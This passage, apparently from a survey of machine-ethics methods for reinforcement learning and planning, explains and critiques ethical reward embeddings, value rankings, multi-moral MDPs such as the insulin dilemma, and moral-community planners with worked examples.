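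In the 2022 experiment, the agent trained for 5,000 iterations with Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm. It learned to use the bin, and its values settled within 1,500 episodes. The training section gives the weight as 0.71, but the worked example gives 7.1. With ethical rewards of 1 and −1, a weight of 0.71 would make the Unethical policy optimal. The plotted ethical value of 2.4 suggests that the run used the 2021 rewards.

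Choosing the smallest weight also leaves little room for error. At a weight of 7.1, the Ethical policy totals 2.294 and the Regimented policy 2.282, so a learner whose estimates were off by 1% could pick the wrong policy. A larger weight would widen the gap, but the researchers worry that too large a weight would make an agent disregard its task and hinder learning.

The right agent walks in a fixed way, with some randomness at the start, and has no rewards of its own. It matters ethically only because the designer penalised an act towards it. The penalty would be the same whether the rubbish bruised the agent or blinded it. In a later case study with the same structure, in *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment*, Rodríguez Soto (2023) trained a conversational agent to conduct surveys respectfully while collecting as much information as possible. The agent learned to do so with a simulated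 user in place of a person.

### Two gatherers and a donation box

*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2023) makes the other party a learner too. It uses a Markov game, which extends an MDP to several decision-makers, each with its own actions and rewards. Two agents collect apples on a 4-by-3 grid, and each needs 10 to survive. Apples grow on three of the squares. When one of these is empty and no agent is standing on it, an apple regrows there with probability 0.05 per step. When both agents reach for the same apple, Agent 2, which is more efficient, gets it. The agents can also put apples into a donation box or take them out.

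Each agent has the same rewards:

- **Individual:** −1 for each step with fewer than 10 apples, +1 for gathering an apple and −1 for donating one.
- **Normative:** −1 for trying to take from the box when it already has at least 10 apples.
- **Evaluative:** +0.7 for donating when it has more than 10 apples and the box isn't full.

The method aims to make ethical behaviour a dominant policy, one that is best for each agent whatever the other does. This is stronger than a Nash equilibrium, where each agent's policy only has to be best given the policies the others actually follow. The method calculates a weight for each agent while holding the other's policy fixed, then gives both agents the larger weight. With a five-apple box, Agent 1 needed a weight of 2.6 and Agent 2 needed 1.6. The researchers used 2.6 for both because they thought it unfair to give one agent a stronger incentive.

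The calculation works only if a weight that makes the ethical policies a Nash equilibrium also makes them dominant. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues expect this to hold when some of the agents can achieve the ethical goal without the others, such as when one passer-by can rescue a drowning child.

The researchers tested boxes that held 1, 5 or 15 apples, with weights of 2.2, 2.6 and 1.9. The agents trained for 60,000 episodes of 1,500 steps, and then the researchers ran 50 simulations of 400 steps for each box. In a comparison game, the agents received only their individual rewards. The Gini ratio measures inequality between the two agents, from 0 for equal shares to 1 when one agent has everything.

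| Game | Agent 1's apples | Agent 2's apples | Apples left in box | Both survive | Gini ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual rewards only | 8.5 | 34.5 | 0 | 40% | 0.60 |
| Box for 1 apple | 15.5 | 27.5 | 1.0 | 100% | 0.28 |
| Box for 5 apples | 15.1 | 21.4 | 5.0 | 100% | 0.18 |
| Box for 15 apples | 12.4 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 100% | 0.08 |

The rise in survival is impressive, and a box that holds one apple is enough to produce it. The fall in the Gini ratio is less encouraging, because the shares become more equal mainly when Agent 2 gives away apples that nobody then uses. With the largest box, over a third of the apples end up in storage, and both agents have fewer than with the smallest. Agent 1, whom the donations are supposed to help, ends up with 12.4 apples instead of 15.5.

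Computing the weight took an hour for each box, and training took 24 hours. The researchers also tested agents without the embedding, using a multi-objective learning algorithm that ranks one objective above the other. When the agents ranked ethics first, both survived, though Agent 2 had about five fewer apples than under the embedding. When they ranked their own objective first, only Agent 2 survived. The researchers use this to argue for changing the environment's rewards, since a designer may not control which algorithm other people's agents use.

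#### Earning praise twice for the same apple

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues state that the size of the reward for donating doesn't matter, and that 2.34 would lead to the same ethical behaviour as 0.7. The printed rules suggest otherwise. An agent with plenty of apples could take one from the box, for a normative reward of −1, and put it back on the next step for 2.34. With the game's discount factor of 0.8, each round would add

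$$-1+0.8\times2.34=0.87$$

to its ethical total. The method begins by finding the policy with the highest total ethical reward, so it would choose this pointless cycle as its model of beneficence. At 0.7, a round loses 0.44, and the agent has no reason to start.

The rescaling theorem applies only when one policy can maximise both ethical entries. In this game, an agent gets the most praise by breaking the norm, so that condition fails even at 0.7. The experiment worked because the designers happened to choose a small enough reward for donating.

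#### Whose hunger counts

The multi-agent version adds a position, apples and rewards for the other party, Agent 1, so the model represents Agent 1's hunger as a loss to Agent 1 itself. Agent 1 can also respond to that loss by taking apples from the box.

Agent 1's hunger doesn't affect Agent 2's rewards. Agent 2 earns 0.7 for a donation whether Agent 1 is starving or has 50 apples. In one published run with the largest box, Agent 1 took its last apple at step 197, and Agent 2 kept donating until step 292. The researchers computed Agent 2's ethical policy in a model where Agent 1 always stood still. They could do this because a dominant policy is best regardless of what other agents do.

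They also require equal treatment, meaning that the same act earns the same ethical reward whoever performs it. This requirement concerns fairness between the agents who act, not between those affected. The researchers contrast their method with earlier work that changed agents' rewards so that each agent gave weight to the others' interests.

So ethical behaviour still depends on the reward the designer sets for acts towards others, even though the others are learners. The arrangement works best for parties who can look after themselves once help is available. In the hospital, patient B could perhaps collect medicine from a box, but patient A is asleep and can't do anything about a noisy robot.

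### Ranking several values

A machine usually has to respect more than one value. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023) give each value its own reward and rank the values from most to least important. The ethical policy follows this ranking strictly, so a lower value matters only when policies tie on all the higher ones. They include the machine's own objective in the ranking as the value of "achievement", which can take any place except first.

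They prove that in a finite model, some set of positive weights always reproduces such a ranking. They start with two values and find a weight that lets the higher-ranked one prevail. They then treat the pair as a single reward, add a more important value and repeat the step, so each new weight must be large enough for its value to outweigh all the lower ones combined.

The weights don't always have to be large. In the researchers' example with three values and four actions, weights of 100, 10 and 1 select the right action, but so do 4, 3 and 1. Equal weights would also select it, because that action does well on all three values. The ranking matters when the values favor different actions.

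*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a self-driving car with a ranking of the values of safety, achievement and comfort. The car learned to follow the ranking, and its behaviour changed when the order changed.

In the 2023 tests on artificial problems, the algorithm handled up to seven objectives and almost a million states in under five hours, but the time grew exponentially with the number of values. Seven objectives may be enough for a list of values, but they would be too few if a designer wanted a separate objective for each person on a ward.

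### When a learner's behaviour counts as moral

Knoks and Slavkovik propose a test for whether it makes sense to call a reinforcement learner's behaviour moral. The system must have a moral reward function separate from the reward for its own goals. A policy is then moral to the extent that it scores well on that function, just as it is rational to the extent that it scores well on the agent's own reward.

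Knoks and Slavkovik apply the test to a version of the video game Pac-Man in which Noothigattu and colleagues trained the player not to eat ghosts. The player learned one policy for scoring points and another from demonstrations of good behaviour, and a third component switched between them. The rewards inferred from the demonstrations mixed points for eating dots with penalties for eating ghosts. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that there is no principled basis for calling the result moral or immoral, even when the player eats no ghosts.

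The ethical embedding does better on this test because its reward vector keeps the ethical entries separate. The learner receives only the weighted sum, but anyone with the original vector can still check how well the learned policy scores on the ethical entries alone.

Passing the test shows only that a system has a moral standard, which may be a bad one. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss another system whose "ethical utility function" gives the highest reward, in one state, for killing three people. By the test, killing them there is the morally right policy. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues similarly warn that, under their own method, agents will maximise the wrong ethical rewards if a malicious designer supplies them. They therefore want an ethics expert to oversee any real application.

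#### A ranking that never changes

Knoks and Slavkovik first object that the embedding fixes the relative importance of values for all situations. Saving the drowning child matters more than keeping the dinner promise, but in other situations the promise could matter more than the other person's welfare. A single ranking of welfare and promises can't be right in both cases.

Work by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues provides a partial reply. They note that ethicists regard the main values of bioethics as equally important at first sight, and that people commonly prioritise some of them in a particular application. A hospital and a taxi company could therefore use different rankings, but this doesn't help a single robot that faces both kinds of situation in one afternoon.

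A better solution, as with ranked norms, is to write exceptions into the rewards. A designer could rank promises first but remove the penalty for breaking one whenever a child is drowning. However, the rewards would then be the same as if no promise had been broken, so the model would include no reason to apologise.

#### Achievement as a moral value

The second objection, from Knoks and Slavkovik, is that achievement, meaning the agent's success at its own objective, belongs to self-interest rather than morality. If achievement always ranked last, the agent would choose the most rational policy among the moral ones. But achievement can rank higher, so they argue that designers sometimes train the agent to sacrifice morality to its own goals.

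This objection doesn't apply to the 2021 embedding or the apple game, where the individual objective always comes after ethics. For the ranked version, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues point out that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz counts achievement, which he defines in terms of competence and personal success, among his ten basic human values. They don't let achievement rank first, because the end doesn't justify the means. Schwartz's list makes it reasonable to call achievement a value, but the list covers what people care about, which includes many things that aren't moral.

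There is a stronger defence, which the researchers don't make. Suppose every car journey involves some jolting. If comfort strictly outranks achievement, the best policy is to stay parked. Ranking achievement above comfort avoids this, and a slightly bumpy ride doesn't seem immoral. A machine's task can also serve someone else's interests. The hospital robot gains nothing from a delivery, but patient B gets the medicine sooner. Calling the delivery "achievement" hides B's interest in it, and a designer who automatically ranked achievement last would also rank B's interest last.

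## Planning under several moral theories at once

The people who approve a system may disagree about which values should come first, or whether values can be ranked. A hospital's lawyers might want strict rules, while its doctors want whatever does patients the most good. The planner then has to find a plan that satisfies everyone, or one that each side finds more acceptable than the alternatives.

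### Requiring every principle

Svegliato and colleagues suggest that joining the stakeholders' moral principles with "and" could perhaps resolve their conflicts:

$$\rho(\pi)=\rho_1(\pi)\wedge\rho_2(\pi)\wedge\dots\wedge\rho_n(\pi)$$

Planning under several moral theories at once is easy to implement, because each principle adds its own constraint to the optimization program. But any stakeholder can veto a policy, so there may be no policy that satisfies every constraint.

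In the hospital example, suppose one group limits patient A's expected loss to 2 units, and another limits the benefit that patient B can expect to miss to 2 units. With $x$ and $y$ again as the probabilities of the corridor and the detour, the constraints are $4x\le2$ and $5y\le2$, so $x$ can be at most 0.5 and $y$ at most 0.4. They have to add up to 1, so the system is unrealizable, although either limit alone would be fine. Two limits $\tau_A$ and $\tau_B$ are compatible only if

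$$\frac{\tau_A}{4}+\frac{\tau_B}{5}\ge1.$$

Even a single principle can rule out every policy. In one of Nashed and colleagues' lane-merging tests, where some states carried an extra risk of an accident, a principle that limited the harm to each of the other drivers left no policy at tolerances below 0.5. Stopping is sensible when a task is too dangerous, but less so when the only problem is disagreement and somebody is waiting for medicine.

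### Hypothetical retrospection

A different approach compares the available plans and chooses the one that is easiest to defend. It comes from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's procedure of hypothetical retrospection, in which the decision-maker considers how a decision would look in hindsight after each possible outcome. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, turned the procedure into a program for single decisions.

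They illustrate it with Hansson's example of a choice between an apple and a coin toss that wins a holiday in Hawaii on heads and nothing on tails. Someone who tosses the coin and loses can still defend the choice, because it offered a good chance of something far better than an apple, whereas someone who takes the apple has no such defence for passing up the holiday. The procedure therefore selects the coin toss. Hansson uses "negative retrospection" for the discovery that a decision was flawed given what the person knew at the time. He avoids the word "regret" because people often regret things they couldn't have foreseen.

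In the program, each possible outcome supplies an argument that the action leading to it was acceptable. An outcome of one action attacks an outcome of another if the answer to two questions is yes:

1. Did the attacked outcome violate a moral principle that the attacking outcome didn't?
2. Was the attacked action more likely to violate that principle in the first place?

For utilitarianism, the questions become whether the attacking outcome has higher utility and whether its action had higher expected utility. The program selects an action that faces no attacks. If there isn't one, it selects the action with the lowest probability of ending in an attacked outcome.

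The test case is a library system that could recommend a useful book to a student the night before a test, but only by using other students' borrowing records. The student passes with probability $0.6\times0.7+0.4\times0.3=0.54$ with the recommendation and 0.3 without it. If the system recommends the book, there is a 5% chance that the other students find out their records were used. If a pass has utility 1 and discovery has utility −1, the system recommends the book. If discovery has utility −5, the expected utility of recommending it falls to $0.54-0.25=0.29$, just below 0.3, so the system does not recommend it. The system also makes no recommendation if it counts only passing but has a rule against misusing data, because every outcome of recommending the book breaks that rule, whereas not recommending it can be attacked only in the 70% of cases where the student fails.

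When utilitarianism is the only theory, the procedure always picks the action with the highest expected utility. No outcome of that action can be attacked, because no other action has a higher expected utility. Any action with a lower expected utility has at least one outcome worse than the best outcome of the chosen action, and that outcome is attacked. Kolker and colleagues criticise expected utility for reducing every outcome to one number, but their method departs from it only when the designer adds other theories or divides utilities into classes that can't be traded off against each other. They concede that combining incompatible theories could produce "worst of both worlds" solutions.

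### The multi-moral MDP

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) extends the method from single actions to whole policies. Its multi-moral MDP has the usual states, actions and transition probabilities, a fixed number of steps (the horizon), and a set of moral theories, but no task reward.

The theories don't need a common unit because each has its own "moral consideration". This defines what counts as morally relevant in a transition, how to combine it with probabilities and which results are better. Under utilitarianism, the morally relevant information is a number, and the planner computes its expected total. Under an absolute ban on theft, it is true or false, and the planner records a violation if there is any chance of one.

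Stakeholders can put the theories in a weak lexicographic order, a ranking that allows ties. A tie can mean that they consider two theories equally important or that they are unsure which is right. The researchers contrast this with Ecoffet and Lehman's voting system, in which each theory has a limited budget of votes and a degree of credence between 0 and 1.

Under theory $m$, outcome $h$ of policy $\pi$ attacks outcome $h'$ of policy $\pi'$ if

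$$W_m(h)\succ W_m(h')\quad\text{and}\quad W_m(\pi)\succ W_m(\pi'),$$

where $W_m$ is the worth that the theory assigns to an outcome or expects from a policy, and $\succ$ means "is better than". The ranking blocks the attack if a higher-ranked theory expects more from $\pi'$ than from $\pi$. The planner then chooses the policy with the lowest non-acceptability:

$$N(\pi)=\sum_h P(h)\times(\text{number of theories under which } h \text{ faces an attack})$$

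This version of the formula matches the reported results. The printed version counts each attacking outcome separately, so describing the same events in finer detail would change a policy's score.

### Hal, Carla and the insulin

The researchers' main example is an old ethical dilemma. Hal has diabetes and has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some but hasn't given him permission to enter her house and take it.

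In the simplest version, Hal's next insulin delivery is two hours away. If he waits, he has a 0.6 chance of dying in each hour. If he steals insulin, either he or its owner may die. Each death has a utility of −10. The two moral theories, utilitarianism and an absolute ban on stealing, have equal rank.

| Plan | Outcome | Probability | Utility | Theory behind the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Both live | 0.16 | 0 | None |
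| Wait | Hal dies in the first hour | 0.60 | −10 | Utilitarianism |
| Wait | Hal dies in the second hour | 0.24 | −10 | Utilitarianism |
| Steal | Both live | 0.60 | 0 | Ban on stealing |
| Steal | Hal dies | 0.15 | −10 | Ban on stealing |
| Steal | Carla dies | 0.15 | −10 | Ban on stealing |
| Steal | Both die | 0.10 | −20 | Ban on stealing |

Stealing has an expected utility of −5 and waiting −8.4, so utilitarianism favours stealing. But every outcome of stealing breaks the ban, which gives stealing a non-acceptability of 1.0. Waiting has a lower non-acceptability of $0.60+0.24=0.84$, so the planner recommends that Hal wait.

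Ranking the two theories equally favours the ban on stealing. Even if stealing were certain to save Hal and harmed nobody, it would score 1.0 and waiting would score 0.84, because Hal has a 16% chance of surviving anyway. Making each death a thousand times worse wouldn't change the scores, since an attack depends only on which outcome is better, not on how much better. Ranking utilitarianism above the ban blocks all the attacks on stealing and changes the recommendation from waiting to stealing.

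#### A longer wait

In the full experiment, the delivery is 200 minutes away, and this time is divided into 20 steps. Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying at each step without insulin. If he goes to Carla's house, he has a 0.2 chance of being arrested and forced to wait. While searching, he can leave money, and a large sum has a 0.7 chance of covering the insulin's cost. After a theft, Carla has a 0.1 chance of dying at each step until the delivery, when Hal replaces what he took.

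Kolker and colleagues split utilitarianism into two theories, one that counts only Hal's well-being and one that counts only Carla's. Some runs add a ban on stealing, or a ban on stealing without compensation.

| Theories | Plan | Hal's expected utility | Carla's expected utility | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla equal | Steal | −8.931 | −1.101 | 0.109 |
| Carla above Hal | Wait | −10.211 | 0 | 0 |
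| Hal above Carla | Steal | −8.931 | −1.101 | 0 |
| Hal, Carla and the ban equal | Steal | −8.931 | −1.101 | 0.237 |
| Hal, Carla and the ban on uncompensated theft | Steal and leave a large sum | −8.931 | −1.101 | 0.147 |

Kolker and colleagues say that stealing matches intuition because Hal's life is at greater risk, but the probabilities show that the theft helps Hal only slightly more than it harms Carla. To get the insulin, Hal has to survive a step, avoid arrest and survive another step, with probability $0.4\times0.8\times0.4=0.128$. Carla then has to last about 18 steps without insulin, which gives her a $1-0.9^{18}$, or 85%, chance of dying. The plan therefore gives Hal about a 13% chance of living and Carla about an 11% chance of dying. Since Hal almost certainly dies if he waits, the theft saves only about 0.02 lives on average.

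The 11% is also the non-acceptability score of 0.109. Kolker and colleagues suggest this score comes from outcomes where Hal steals the insulin and dies anyway. But under their rules, Hal's theory can't attack stealing, because no other plan gives him a better expectation. The attacks come from Carla's theory, in the outcomes where she dies.

The same arithmetic explains why the ban on stealing, which prevailed in the two-hour version, now loses. It adds only 0.128 to the score for stealing, because Hal usually dies before he can take anything. Waiting scores almost 1, since Hal's theory attacks every outcome in which he dies. An "absolute" ban therefore carries less weight when the would-be thief is likely to fail. With the ban on uncompensated theft, the addition is $0.128\times0.3=0.038$, the chance that Hal steals and his payment falls short. (The published table ranks Carla's theory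 below the others in that run, but 0.147 fits equal ranks.)

### Goals and a budget for morality

Because a machine usually also has a task to complete, Kolker and colleagues add goal states, a cost for each step and a budget, in what they call a multi-moral stochastic shortest path problem. The planner discards every policy whose expected cost exceeds the budget. Of the rest, it keeps those with the lowest non-acceptability, then picks the one with the lowest expected cost.

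The budget prevents "positive moral loops", in which a machine keeps doing good and never finishes its task. Without it, a system that manages a company's investments might donate to charity until the company went bankrupt. Policies may also depend on the time step, so the system can donate for a while and then stop.

In the insulin experiment, the goal is for Hal to have insulin, each step costs 1 and the budget is 18.5. When Carla's theory is the only moral theory, the chosen plan has an expected cost of 18.387 and lowers Carla's expected loss by 30%, from 1.101 to 0.771. These figures fit a plan in which Hal leaves a large sum and takes the insulin only if the money covers its cost. Carla's theory counts only her survival, so the payment helps her only because the money falls short 30% of the time and Hal then leaves the insulin. The researchers had excluded random policies partly because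 randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions, but this plan still relies on randomness in the environment.

Adding the ban on stealing produces the same plan, with a non-acceptability of zero. Waiting at home has a cost of 20, so the planner discards it before comparing policies, and every remaining plan risks a theft. The zero means only that none of the remaining plans was better, so someone may still have grounds for complaint.

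### Finding the plan

The planner first searches for the Pareto optimal policies, and only then compares their outcomes. The search is a version of AO*, an algorithm that explores the states reachable from the start instead of sweeping through all of them:

1. Give each new combination of state and time step an optimistic estimate of its moral worth and cost.
2. Working backwards in time, combine each action's immediate worth with the possible worths of the states that follow. The result is a set of vectors, with one entry per consideration.
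3. Remove vectors that are over budget or Pareto dominated.
4. Expand the states that the remaining policies can reach, and repeat until nothing new appears and the values settle.

The insulin problem has 286 combinations of state and time step. The search expanded 243 of them, or 271 with the budget, so it saved little computation. It found eight undominated policies without the budget and four with it. Each run took between 44 and 59 milliseconds on a 2020 laptop, and runs that included a theory about stealing took longer.

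Larger problems will take far longer, because the number of possible outcomes can grow exponentially with the horizon. Two possibilities at each of 20 steps give over a million histories. Kolker and colleagues recommend the algorithm for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny, and propose sampling outcomes or looking only a few steps ahead.

### Promoting and demoting values

Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Markov Decision Processes with Moral Worth as Rewards*, take a different route and translate every theory into the same terms. An Ethical MDP has a list of values, each of which the designer marks as positive (such as honesty), negative (such as greed) or neutral. Every transition promotes a value, demotes it or leaves it alone. The reward counts four things separately:

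| | Promoted | Demoted |
|---|---|---|
| Positive value | Good caused | Good undone |
| Negative value | Harm caused | Harm repaired |

The planner first minimises harm and then does the most good it can with the policies that remain. Harm is the expected total of

$$\text{harm caused}-(1-\varepsilon)\times\text{harm repaired},\qquad 0<\varepsilon<1.$$

The $\varepsilon$ makes causing harm and repairing it slightly worse than never causing it. In the researchers' example, one policy causes 1 unit of harm, a second causes 2 and repairs 1, and a third causes 2 and repairs none. Their scores are 1, $1+\varepsilon$ and 2, so the procedure chooses the first, even though the third does the most good. If there is also a task, its reward decides between policies that tie on both harm and good. The procedure doesn't require a policy to meet every demand, as a conjunction of constraints does, so conflicting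 principles can't rule out every policy.

*Processus de décision markoviens éthiques* (Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues, 2023), the longer French version, encodes the same three theories as Svegliato and colleagues. Entering a forbidden state promotes a negative value, and leaving it demotes that value. Neglecting a duty promotes a negative value that nothing can repair. For virtue ethics, staying on an exemplary trajectory promotes a positive value. If the machine chooses the exemplar's action but still leaves the trajectory, it only undoes good, whereas choosing a different action also causes harm. This gives some credit for intention, which the earlier encoding ignored.

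Other parts of the translation are less convincing. If the hospital forbids the occupied corridor, entering it counts as causing harm and leaving it counts as repairing that harm. Ignoring discounting, the trip scores only $\varepsilon$, although patient A is now awake. The encoding of virtue ethics also allows a positive moral loop. Every carefully driven road counts as good, and doing good ranks above arriving, so a car that followed the printed definitions would keep driving. The reported travel losses are too small for this to have happened, so the experiment presumably prevented it.

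In those experiments, which reuse Svegliato and colleagues' city, combining principles could reduce the task value by more than the sum of their separate reductions. On the first trip, cautious driving reduced it by 36.12% and avoiding highways and the school reduced it by 11.54%, but doing both reduced it by 64.38%. On the third trip, avoiding those places caused no loss by itself, but combining it with cautious driving increased the loss from cautious driving by almost 7 percentage points.

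A badly worded principle can easily go unnoticed. Forbidding "inconsiderate" driving by itself caused no loss in performance on any trip. Stojanovski and colleagues define such driving as normal or high speed in heavy pedestrian traffic. A duty to drive slowly in heavy traffic rules out the same behaviour, yet it caused a 15.47% loss on the first trip. The absence of any loss fits Svegliato and colleagues' narrower definition, which covers only normal speed and so lets a car comply by driving past the pedestrians at high speed.

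### Whose preferences count

Kolker and colleagues leave the choice of theories to stakeholders, who may be owners, regulators or the people affected. But the multi-moral MDP accepts only one ranking of those theories. If Hal would put his own life first and Carla would put hers first, somebody has to merge their rankings before planning starts. The ranking also shows only which theories matter most, not how an outcome affects the person who supplied it.

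In the insulin case, that information comes from the theories. In the two-hour version, the state records who is alive, but the utility is −10 whether Hal or Carla dies. The 20-step version records their losses separately by giving each of them their own "theory", so the planner's output can show that the theft helps Hal and endangers Carla. This improves on a single penalty for stealing.

The model still describes both people in very little detail. Hal's well-being is essentially his survival, and in the runs with a budget he has no moral weight, because his getting insulin is just the goal of the task. Carla's survival counts, but her home, money and consent don't. Payment, large or small, makes no difference under her theory, and compensation counts in Hal's favor only under a rule about theft. Hal can wait, break in, pay or leave, but he can't ask Carla for the insulin.

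Treating people as theories also discards the size of their gains and losses. In the hospital example, suppose A's well-being and B's well-being are two theories of equal rank. The corridor faces an attack on A's behalf and the detour faces one on B's, so both score 1. If the robot had a 10% chance of passing without disturbing A, the corridor's score would fall to 0.9 and the robot would choose it, even if disturbing A lowered A's well-being by 400 units.

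Stojanovski's *Un modèle éthique pour les MDP multi-agents* extends the Ethical MDP by giving each person a separate ranking of values. Each agent weighs others' values according to an empathy coefficient between 0 and 1. In the paper's example, Anna discovers that Bob is lying to Claire and wonders whether to tell Claire. Bob ranks privacy above truth, so Anna stays silent if she takes his values into account. Her silence suits Bob, who is lying, and the example doesn't include a ranking for Claire.

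## Giving each affected party its own states and values

Claire's interests play no part in Anna's decision because nobody wrote them down. In *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities* (2021), Nashed and colleagues try to make such omissions easier to notice. Their planner is an ECAS with an explicit list of the parties who count, each with its own states and values, and its moral principles refer to that list.

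### The moral community and its model

The moral community is the set $I=\{1,\dots,N\}$ of agents whose interests count in the planner's ethical decision. Someone has to choose its members before the mathematics starts, and philosophers disagree about who belongs. Many utilitarians include all humans and many animals, because they are conscious. Other theories include only beings who can reason, or only the parties to a social contract, and a few philosophers have argued for including inanimate things.

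The moral community model then describes some or all of the members:

$$\mathcal{M}=\{(S_1,V_1),(S_2,V_2),\dots,(S_M,V_M)\}$$

The set $S_i$ contains the situations that member $i$ can be in, and $V_i$ gives the value of each situation to that member. In the hospital, patient A could have the states "asleep", worth 4, and "awake", worth 0. Patient B could have "still waiting", worth 0, and "treated early", worth 5. These values match A's loss of 4 and B's gain of 5 when the robot uses the corridor.

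### Exclusive, selective and inclusive planners

An ECAS is exclusive if its ethical context contains no moral community model, inclusive if the model covers every member of the community, and selective if it covers only some. An exclusive ECAS can still protect people, but only through rules that don't refer to their individual situations.

Planners can also be classified by what they represent about the members. A state-aware planner represents the situations the members may be in. A value-aware planner also represents how good those situations are for them, and a transition-aware planner represents how its own actions change their situations. The most extreme case is joint planning, which combines everybody's decisions into one problem that usually takes too much computation to solve.

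Nashed and colleagues define these classes for ECAS only, but the same criteria can be applied, somewhat loosely, to other planners.

| Planner | Class | How affected parties appear |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden states, duties and moral exemplars | Exclusive | Pedestrians are a traffic level in the task model |
| Vacuum robot with weighted norms | Exclusive | The person has a position and labels such as "talking", but no values |
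| MoralityGym | Exclusive | Characters have positions, types and a flag for harm, but no values |
| Apple-gathering game | Exclusive | Each gatherer has states and rewards, but neither one's ethical rewards depend on the other's hunger |
| Insulin problem with 20 steps | Inclusive, if only Hal and Carla count | Each has a survival state and a separate utility |
| Anna, Bob and Claire | Selective | Bob has a ranking of values and Claire has none |

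The vacuum robot is a borderline case. It tracks the person's location and activity, so it seems state-aware, but the formal definition of a moral community model also requires a value function.

A planner can also be called "inclusive" while leaving out parties it affects, because the label depends on whom the designer counts as part of the moral community. Nashed and colleagues say that a road's community could reasonably include cyclists, pedestrians, construction workers, emergency vehicles and nearby businesses. For simplicity, their examples include only other motorists. Their planner is inclusive if the community consists only of motorists, but it would be selective if the community also included the construction workers beside the closed lane.

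### Where the others are, and what happens to them

To predict its effect on somebody, the planner needs estimates of where that person is and how its action would change their situation. Nashed and colleagues provide these estimates with two functions for each member.

The correspondence function $p_i(s,s_i)$ is the probability that member $i$ is in state $s_i$ when the planner is in state $s$. If the planner's car is at the front of the left lane, no other car can be there, so every other car has zero probability of being in that state.

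The impact function $f_i(s,s',s_i,s_i')$ is the probability that the planner's move from $s$ to $s'$ causes member $i$ to go from $s_i$ to $s_i'$. For example, if the car at the front of a lane merges, each car behind it moves up one place.

A member's current expected value averages over the states they may be in:

$$\hat V_i(s)=\sum_{s_i}p_i(s,s_i)\,V_i(s_i)$$

Their future expected value, if the planner takes action $a$, also averages over what may happen to the planner and, as a result, to them:

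$$\check V_i^{a}(s)=\sum_{s_i}p_i(s,s_i)\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\sum_{s_i'}f_i(s,s',s_i,s_i')\,V_i(s_i')$$

Suppose the hospital robot can't observe whether A is asleep but estimates the probability at 0.8, and that passing through the corridor wakes a sleeping patient half the time. A's expected value is $0.8\times4=3.2$ before the robot passes and $0.8\times0.5\times4=1.6$ afterward, so the expected loss is 1.6. In the original example, A is certainly asleep and the robot certainly wakes A, so the loss is 4.

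The second formula leaves out anything that happens to a member during the step. An ordinary value function adds the reward for the step to the value of the next state, but $\check V_i^a$ contains only the value of the next state. A driver who spends a step waiting in the same place therefore loses nothing by this measure, although the wait reduces the driver's reward by one unit. A robot that bumps into a patient also counts as harmless if the patient stays in the same bed with the same prospects. A designer can fix the second case by adding a state for "has just been bumped".

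### The Golden Rule and act utilitarianism

The Golden Rule principle limits how much any one member may lose:

$$\rho_G(\pi)=\bigwedge_{s}\bigwedge_{i\in\mathcal M}\Bigl[\hat V_i(s)-\check V_i^{\pi(s)}(s)\le\tau\Bigr]$$

Before solving, the planner checks every action in every state. If an action would lower some member's expected value by more than the tolerance $\tau$, the planner sets that action's occupancy to zero.

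This rule forbids harming people, whereas the traditional Golden Rule tells you to treat others as you would want them to treat you, which involves imagining yourself in their place. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) is closer to the traditional rule. Its learning agent imagines swapping places with another agent and scores the result with its own learned values. It then averages this score with its own prospects, using a "selfishness" weight. The designer doesn't have to write a value function for the other agent, but the method assumes that the two agents have similar rewards. If a delivery robot imagined being woken in A's place, it wouldn't count this as bad, because it doesn't need sleep.

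*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) discusses a version of the Golden Rule that, like Nashed and colleagues' principle, is based on other people's preferences. The time needed to check it grows only in proportion to the number of other agents. However, it lacks the recursive element in most formulations of the rule, under which you should apply the Golden Rule to others as you would want them to apply it to you.

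A loss is a decline from the member's present situation. A robot that takes the detour denies B a gain of 5 but leaves B no worse off than before, so the robot complies. This baseline causes trouble when someone's situation is getting worse anyway. If B's condition would fall by 3 during the detour, a tolerance of 2 would rule out the detour because of B and the corridor because of A, making the system unrealizable.

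The tolerance also applies to each step separately. With a tolerance of 2, a robot could lower A's value by 2 on each of ten steps, for a total loss of 20, and still comply. The tolerance on prima facie duties covers the whole plan, so it doesn't let violations build up this way.

Act utilitarianism uses the same predictions but adds them up:

$$\rho_U(\pi)=\bigwedge_{s}\Bigl[\pi(s)\in\mathop{\arg\max}_{a}{}^{\tau}\sum_{i\in\mathcal M}\check V_i^{a}(s)\Bigr]$$

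The operator $\arg\max^\tau$ returns every action whose total is within $\tau$ of the best. In each state, at least one action has the best total, so the system is always realizable. The principle is linear because the designer fixes each $V_i$ in advance, so the planner can work out the permitted actions before searching for a policy. The drawback is that $V_i$ doesn't change with the planner's later choices. The robot can predict that A will be awake after this step, but A's value doesn't reflect what the robot will do to A on the next one.

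A sum also makes sense only if the members' values are on the same scale. Where they aren't, Nashed and colleagues suggest normalizing them, which can change the verdict. One common method assigns 0 to each person's worst state and 1 to their best. Suppose A's values range over 4 units and B's over 50, because B is much sicker and has more to lose. Using the corridor then counts as $-4/4=-1$ for A and $+5/50=+0.1$ for B. The total changes from +1 to −0.9, so normalizing has weakened B's claim because B is sicker.

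### The corridor again

The two principles disagree about the hospital. Using the corridor changes the patients' total by $-4+5=+1$, and the detour changes it by 0.

| Principle | Tolerance | Routes permitted | Route taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0 | Corridor | Corridor |
| Act utilitarianism | 1 or more | Both | Corridor |
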